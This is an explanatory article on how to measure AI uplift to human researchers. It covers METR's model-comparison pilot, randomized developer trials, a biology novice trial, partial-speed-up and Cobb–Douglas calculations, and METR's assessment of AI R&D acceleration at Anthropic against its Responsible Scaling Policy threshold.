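The hybrid runs with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active human work to reach the performance that the runs with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. METR did this work to try out the method and published it as a research note, a format for unpolished work that gets less review than its main research.

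Everyone in the pilot had AI, so it compares two models rather than AI with no AI. Fable 5 might make people about 2.7 times as fast as they would be on their own if Opus 4.6 makes them 1.5 times as fast, or 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 makes no difference. The pilot's results fit both cases. The 2.7 figure is also rough, because it multiplies two speed-ups, 1.5 and 1.8, that might apply to different stages of the work.

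The pilot also counts human time but not computing costs. Suppose a researcher costs $100 an hour and the newer model saves 3.6 hours but adds $500 in model costs. The employer then pays $140 more for the same result, which may still be worthwhile if researchers are scarce and money is available. Active human time also excludes hours when an agent works while the person does something else, so halving the human work doesn't necessarily halve the number of days needed to get a result.

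More participants would make the estimate for METR's script more precise, but they wouldn't show how the speed-up varies between tasks. A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes a broader test of about 50 tasks that take a person with AI an hour on average. It estimates the cost at roughly $10,000 for each new model, or perhaps ten times that with experts in a field such as AI research. To save money, the test would time only people with AI and estimate how long the work would take without it. For example, the post estimates that writing a basic JavaScript interpreter would take 80 hours without AI. If someone with AI finishes it in an hour, the calculated speed-up is 80 times, but if the work would really have taken 40 hours without AI, the true speed-up is 40 times.

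### Four ways to score the difference

Suppose two groups start with a script that takes 600 seconds to run, and one group has a newer model. The table gives each group's average best runtime so far, in seconds. All the numbers are invented.

| Hours of active human work | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 540 | 540 |
| 2 | 480 | 480 |
| 3 | 440 | 380 |
| 4 | 400 | 300 |
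| 6 | 340 | 260 |
| 8 | 300 | 240 |

METR's 1.8 is a ratio of the times needed to reach the same result. Such a ratio can vary with the result chosen, so a speed-up needs a stated target. In the table, the group with the older model takes eight hours to get down to 300 seconds and the other group takes four, so the speed-up is 2. But both groups take two hours to reach 480 seconds, so the speed-up for that target is 1. Perhaps everyone spends the first two hours reading the script and making obvious repairs, for which either model is good enough.

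The speed-up is undefined for a target of 240 seconds because the group with the older model doesn't reach it within eight hours. An evaluator can only give a lower limit in such cases, because the slower group might succeed in the ninth hour or never. For a target of 260 seconds, the newer model's group takes six hours and the other group would need more than eight, so the speed-up is more than 8/6, or 1.33.

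Leaving out the people who never reach the target would distort the comparison even more. Suppose two out of ten people using the older model reach it in five hours each, and nine out of ten using the newer model reach it in six hours on average. The newer model would look slower, although it helped far more people reach the target.

METR avoided the problem by using the final performance of the Opus 4.6 runs as its target, which the Fable 5 runs also reached. The drawback is that any luck in that final result affects the speed-up. If the older model's group in the table had been unlucky and finished at 340 seconds, the newer model's group would have matched it after about three and a half hours, and the speed-up would be 2.3 instead of 2.

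A second score compares the two groups' results after the same amount of time. After eight hours, the newer model's group has a script that runs in 240 seconds, 20% less than the other group's 300. This score can be calculated even if one group never catches up with the other. But it is harder to interpret, because cutting the last 20% of the runtime may take an afternoon on one script and a month on another. If a script is already close to the fastest its hardware allows, even a far better model can't improve it much. As with RE-Bench scores, the choice of scale also affects how large the difference looks.

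The third score is the chance of passing a threshold, which is calculated from each person's result instead of the group average. If three out of ten people with the older model get the script below 270 seconds within eight hours, and seven out of ten do with the newer one, the uplift is 40 percentage points. This is the right score when the threshold itself matters, for example if the script has to finish before the next job starts. But a badly chosen threshold can hide a real difference. If everyone in this example got below 500 seconds and nobody got below 150, either of those thresholds would make the models look equal.

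The fourth score measures what the person adds beyond the AI alone, so evaluators also need runs in which an agent works without human help. If an agent using the newer model gets the script down to 280 seconds in eight hours, and a person working with the model gets it down to 240, the person contributes 40 seconds of the improvement. If the agent also reaches 240, the person adds nothing, although the first three scores don't change. If the agent reaches 220, the person's involvement makes the result 20 seconds worse.

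Human time is a strange measure when agents need hardly any help. Suppose someone spends ten minutes writing instructions, and an agent then works alone for five hours to reach 300 seconds. Human time has fallen from eight hours to ten minutes, a 48-fold speed-up. This frees up the person's attention, but the script is ready only about 1.6 times as fast.

A fault that the scorer misses doesn't affect any of the four scores. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code by recent agents that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems. A hybrid run may do better because a person can tidy the code, but the time spent tidying will only make the run look slower unless the scorer rewards the improvement.

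### The developer trials

METR's earlier studies let people work on their own projects. In early 2025, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. They first listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developers could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks. When they could use AI, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

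The trial measured the change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

If tasks take half as long with AI, S is −50% and the speed-up is 2. On this scale, the 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's pilot is about −45%. Becker and colleagues found an S of +19%, meaning that AI made tasks take 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in machine learning had predicted a cut of 38%, and those in economics 39%.

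This is a good reason not to rely on people's own impressions of how much AI helps them. In Anthropic's biological test of Mythos 5.2, for example, most participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. They may well have been right, but nobody timed a group working without it.

Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but also spent time writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, probably because an expert who already knows the answer gains little from a suggestion but still has to read it. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to unfamiliar or smaller projects, and the models they tested are now far out of date.

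The slowdown in the raw data was 34%. By chance, the tasks in the AI group were somewhat harder, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take without AI. Correcting for this reduces the slowdown to 19%. The correction is not needed when everyone does the same task.

The trial was also small. A reanalysis on LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates the range of results from repeated trials if the effect of AI varied between them as much as effects do in medicine and economics. In that case, 95% of the results would fall between tasks taking 55% less time with AI and taking 193% more. The probability of a slowdown was between 66% and 79%, which is much weaker support for one than the headline result suggests.

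METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the trial's data were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part, as they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. One said this would be "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to the refusals.

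Developers who took part could still hold back tasks, and 30% to 50% told METR (2026) they had done so because they didn't want to do those tasks without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and two that each take two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a speed-up of 2.8. If the developer keeps the last two out of the trial, the other eight take 16 hours either way, and the trial shows no speed-up. Fair coin flips don't correct this, because they apply only to the tasks on which AI makes no difference.

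| Group in METR's second trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, even with more than 800 tasks. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than these figures, because the missing developers and tasks are likely to be the ones AI helps most, but it considers the data only very weak evidence of how much larger.

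One developer also completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so the same task didn't always lead to the same product. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and found it hard to report how long each had taken. If an agent works for four hours and needs one hour of the developer's attention, the developer could reasonably report either figure, and the choice could turn a speed-up into a slowdown. A study that counts active human time avoids this ambiguity because it would record one hour.

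Paying more might persuade developers to work without AI, but they would no longer be a good stand-in for developers who had never had it. *cyborg evals*, another LessWrong post, argues that almost all software engineers now depend on AI and are significantly slower without it than engineers were before it existed. Its example is a task that took people eight hours in 2024 and now takes 20 hours without AI. If someone with AI finishes it in four hours, the speed-up is 5 compared with today's engineers and 2 compared with those of 2024. The speed-up of 2 is closer to what AI has added, while the speed-up of 5 measures how much work would slow down if AI disappeared tomorrow.

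In February, METR listed experiments in which people do a fixed task with or without AI as one of its options. The November pilot also used a fixed task, but gave everyone AI. Participants therefore couldn't hold back their most suitable tasks, and nobody had to work in an unfamiliar way. However, the pilot couldn't directly estimate how much AI adds in total, and it was less realistic than letting people work on their own projects.

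### Novices in a biology laboratory

A fixed-task trial can still include a group without AI if the participants have no established way of working with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices acquire skills that they could misuse. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks, which together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

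The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from AI. The researchers had planned the trial for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few people finishing in either group, the trial could easily miss a large effect. If AI had raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

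Measures of partial progress were more informative. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group succeeded. Participants succeeded most often at growing human cells, which 69% of the AI group and 55% of the others managed, a difference just short of statistical significance. After the trial, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The range for that estimate is 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with either a modest harm or a large benefit.

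To compare speeds when many people never finish, the trial used a restricted mean, which counts anyone who hasn't finished by a fixed limit as taking exactly that long. Suppose the limit is eight weeks, two people succeed after four and six weeks, and two others never succeed. The restricted mean is (4 + 6 + 8 + 8) / 4, or 6.5 weeks. By this measure, the trial's AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Unlike a ratio of finishing times, a restricted mean can always be calculated, but it depends on the limit. With a limit of 12 weeks and no further successes, the four people in the example would average 8.5 weeks.

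The novices often couldn't tell when the AI was wrong. The models frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA assembly task. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Over the weeks, people with AI came to find it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

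Someone speeding up a script finds out about a bad change on the next run, but these novices got no such warning. A large speed-up on a script is therefore poor evidence that AI would help as much on work where mistakes take days to appear. The two groups also differ in expertise. The same model can give little uplift to an expert, who can reject bad suggestions but may not need good ones, and to a novice, who needs more help but is worse at judging it.

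### Choosing what to randomise

| Study | What chance decided | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
| METR's developer trials | Whether AI was allowed on each task | The effect of allowing AI on the tasks that developers submitted |
| Biology trial | Whether each person had AI | The effect of access to AI on novices |
| METR's pilot | Which of two models each person had | The advantage of the newer model on one script |

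Randomly assigning each developer's tasks to allow or forbid AI lets developers serve as their own comparison. Differences in skill largely cancel out, so a trial with only 16 people can be informative. But this design needs many separate tasks, and developers who know their tasks will be randomised can choose which ones to submit. It also estimates the effect of allowing AI rather than the effect of using it. Developers didn't use AI in about 16% of the recorded tasks on which Becker and colleagues allowed it.

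With a single fixed task, evaluators can't test the same person with and without AI, because someone who has already sped up a script remembers how. They have to compare different people, whose speeds vary a lot. Suppose about two thirds of participants take between half and twice the typical time for a task, and a trial finds that participants with AI work twice as fast. With ten people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the speed-up would run from about 1.1 to 3.7 times. With 40 in each group, it would still run from 1.5 to 2.7. A precise estimate therefore requires many participants, which is expensive, especially if they are skilled researchers who each give up a working day.

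If the evaluators set the tasks, randomly assigning people rather than tasks can also prevent participants from holding tasks back. People can still refuse to take part, though. METR expects that having some developers do all their work without AI would deter even more people than having each developer do half of their tasks without it. Those who agreed might be the people who gain least from AI, and the estimate would be accurate only for them.

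Random assignment between two models avoids most of this, since nobody has to give up AI. It also addresses the practical question of how much a new release adds to what researchers already have. Evaluators could repeat the comparison with each new model and multiply the results, much as statisticians link yearly price changes into an index. If one model gave a speed-up of 1.8 over its predecessor and the next gave 1.5, the combined figure would be 2.7. Errors multiply too, so if each of five estimates were 10% too high, the combined figure would be about 61% too high. The task also has to stay hard enough for a better model to make a difference.

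A trial on a fixed task doesn't measure what people do with the time they save. A May 2026 piece listed on METR's Chinese-language research page, *研究*, separates uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. Suppose AI makes a researcher's usual experiments 1.25 times as fast and also lets her build an interactive chart in one hour instead of eight. She builds charts 8 times as fast, but she never built any before because each was worth less to her than eight hours of her time. A trial using only her old experiments would miss the charts, while one using charts would greatly exaggerate how much more valuable her work had become.

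## From faster tasks to faster research

Coding is only one part of a research project, so someone who completes a script-optimization task 1.8 times as fast, as in METR's pilot, won't finish a whole project 1.8 times as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 50 spent on coding and 50 on reading, thinking and discussing results. If coding becomes 1.8 times as fast, it takes about 28 hours and the whole project takes about 78, so the project is only about 1.29 times as fast.

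In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the time for work that AI doesn't affect, and p/s is the reduced time for the rest. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a program.

| Share of the work that speeds up | That share becomes 1.8 times as fast | 8 times as fast | Instantaneous |
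|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.29 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 2.91 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.67 | 4.71 | 10 |

Even if AI did half the work instantly, the project would be only twice as fast. Once AI is very fast at something, widening the range of work it can do helps more than making it even faster.

The formula is exact only if researchers keep doing the same mix of work, one step after another, and AI creates no new work. But researchers do more of a task when it takes less time. A researcher who used to spend a day deciding which of two experiments to code may now code both. Some of the coding then replaces the thinking she used to do to choose between them, and she gains more than the formula predicts.

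When steps run in parallel, research can speed up by less or more than the individual tasks do. If a training run takes ten days and the researcher writes her analysis code while she waits, finishing the code in two days instead of four won't bring the result any sooner. But if she has five agents preparing five experiments at once, she may get through far more work even though no single experiment is ready earlier.

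Checking the AI's output reduces the gain. If the 100-hour project needs ten extra hours of checking, it takes 88 hours instead of 78, and the speed-up falls from 1.29 to 1.14. About 22 hours of checking would cancel the gain.

### Delegated tasks and saved hours

Companies and researchers have tried several broader measures of AI's help, and each can be wrong in a different way. OpenAI counts the tasks delegated to its agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports on the technology site TechRadar that these agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They complete 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

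The time an agent saves depends on more than its completion rate, because someone has to check which attempts failed. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the person redoes the 54% that fail. The average task then takes just under two hours. If such tasks make up half of a researcher's work, the researcher works about 1.2 times as fast overall.

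If staff mostly delegate tasks that they expect agents to manage, the 46% figure is too high for research as a whole. It could also understate how much agents help, since a failed attempt may leave code that a person can finish in an hour. The figure leaves out cost too, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

Surveys instead measure the hours that AI saves. For *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked more than 600 scientists about their use of AI. On average, the scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, this is a speed-up of about 1.2. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking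 what the AI produced. If the seven hours don't already exclude checking time, spending a quarter of them on checking would reduce the speed-up to about 1.15.

These figures may be too high. The study recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Scientists may also misjudge how much time AI saves them, as did the developers in METR's first trial, who believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. But counting hours saved on existing work can miss projects that scientists would never have attempted without AI.

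About 41% of the scientists in the survey also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and can test eight. If AI helps it think of twenty, it will still test only eight, so its results will improve only if it chooses better ones. Choosing better ones takes the research judgment that agents have so far lacked. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder.

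Even an accurate speed figure can exaggerate the value of the extra work. In a May survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported a median 3x increase in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4x to 2x increase in the value of their work. METR suspects that even the value figures are too high.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

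Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies that Anthropic's researchers have become more than twice as productive. He starts with a standard economic model, the Cobb–Douglas function:

research output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which he takes to be half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

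The partial speed-up formula gives only 1.78 for coding that is eight times as fast. This is lower than the Cobb–Douglas estimate because the formula assumes that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, while Cobb–Douglas lets extra code make up for some of the other work. Kwa shows that fixed proportions can't explain the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic. Even if coding took no time, researchers who spent all their hours on the other half of the work could finish only twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. So either researchers have changed how they work, or much of the new code is unlike the old.

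Kwa then varies the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily code can replace other work. At 0, more code is useless without a matching increase in other work, but as the value rises, code can replace that work more easily.

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed to explain eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
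| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers have little reason to write more of it, so only an enormous speed-up could explain the extra code. That speed-up frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the figures.

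The result depends much more on the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. In the Cobb–Douglas version, output doubles only if that share was at least a third, because 8^(1/3) is 2. With a share of a quarter, output would rise by a factor of 1.68.

The estimate also depends on whether a line of code accomplishes as much as it used to. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's new code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the true rise in coding output is about 4.4-fold and research output rises by a factor of 2.1. Researchers may also write code they barely need, such as a web page for watching an experiment, or spend more time coding than they should because it has become fun. Kwa considers a 2.5-fold increase a reasonable central estimate, partly because his calculation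 leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Anthropic's own staff gave a higher figure in a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. The median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on one literal reading, AI would have to be as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood considers that very unlikely.

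### From productive researchers to faster progress

AI progress depends on computing power for experiments and training as well as on researchers' labour, so doubling researchers' productivity less than doubles the pace of progress. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers become 2.83 times as productive and compute stays the same, progress becomes about 1.77 times as fast. To double the pace, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

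This explains how estimates of AI's effect can differ widely without contradicting each other. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay that predates METR's assessment of Anthropic, estimates that AI speeds up engineering by a factor of 1.6 but overall AI progress by only about 1.15. Greenblatt's rule gives nearly the same answer if engineering is half of researchers' work. In the Cobb–Douglas model, a 1.6-fold speed-up of engineering then makes researchers about 1.26 times as productive and progress about 1.14 times as fast.

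The gap between faster tasks and faster research is widest for bounded tasks. Anthropic asks each new model to make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup models achieved on this task rose about 17-fold in 11 months, but that does not mean Anthropic's research became 17 times as fast.

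### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An evaluator can also begin with the pace of progress and then ask how much of any change is due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) takes this approach. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October, and METR assigned the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff to it. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

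Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
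|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The assumption matters because index points have no natural size. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index implies, a small improvement at the top of the scale will look like a large one.

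METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including the other models could distort the comparison. The starting period also matters, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which makes any later recovery look faster.

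The unreleased models, however, strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and the underlying rate did not change. With the newer internal models included, progress continued at the faster pace, and the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9.

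A doubling in the pace of AI progress doesn't by itself prove that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models and turned to reinforcement learning. AI agents could contribute little to research then, so new training methods can nearly double the pace without much help from them.

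METR tried to separate the causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. They think factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. By Greenblatt's rule, researchers would have to be about 2.9 times as productive for that, which is close to Kwa's 2.8. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, since METR's 80% is a subjective guess and Greenblatt's exponents are rough.

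Anthropic's employees don't agree on the cause either. One told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, but they could be consistent with a doubled pace. By the formula for partial speed-ups, making 55% of the work 12 times as fast would make the whole about twice as fast.

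### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and indicate where redactions mattered. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a plausible commercial reason, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it in a passage that Brinsa quotes.

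Readers therefore have to consider how far to trust METR. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund the organisation and that it doesn't accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that wants to keep that access has some reason to soften its criticism. But the main finding was unflattering to a company whose chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. Even seeing the missing evidence might not settle the matter, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

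### The early-warning threshold

On the same day, METR published a second document about the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Cotra explains that under the policy, a doubled pace means twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that acceleration from more compute or other inputs doesn't count.

In August 2026, Anthropic said in a risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the report's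 leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, went further and judged that Anthropic had crossed it. Five days after the review, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold.

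METR (2026) had warned about this kind of case in May, in its review of Anthropic's previous risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

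When a threshold is based on the observed pace, evidence that it has been crossed comes late. METR's main estimate uses about a year of progress since October 2025, and a shorter period would have made it harder to tell a lasting change from one unusually good model. By the time the trend is clear, the company will have been using the faster models for months.

### How people's questions could still lead to faster progress

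When people have more ideas than they can test, AI can greatly speed up research without choosing the questions. Suppose a team tests 100 ideas a year and five of them work. If agents write the code, it can test 300. If the team had been testing its most promising ideas first, the extra 200 might succeed only half as often and produce another five improvements. The team then makes progress twice as fast, although people thought of every idea and no agent would have made much progress on an open-ended project alone.

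Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from researchers making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. It says new ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In one of its scenarios for the future, people still set the direction and judge the results while AI does most of the rest, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more.

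Whatever AI doesn't speed up would then take most of the time. If half of a project becomes eight times as fast, the other half grows from 50% of the total time to 89%. Anthropic expects that human code review could become the bottleneck once Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Automated reviewers help, but one that Anthropic tested on its past code changes would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

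Judgment would also become more important, since someone has to decide which experiments get the available chips. Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgment is improving. It took 129 research sessions in which a person had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the person's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly, so the test can show that models are improving but not that they choose better than researchers.

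Compute limits research, and better judgment can only partly relieve that limit. The team in the example would need three times as many GPU-hours to test three times as many ideas, unless it ran smaller experiments. Kwa estimates that the supply of compute is currently tripling each year. By Greenblatt's rule, that would increase the resources for research about 1.6 times a year even if researchers became no more productive. A shortage of chips or electricity would slow that growth. Anthropic says such a shortage could stall the trend, though it thinks a stall unlikely. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.
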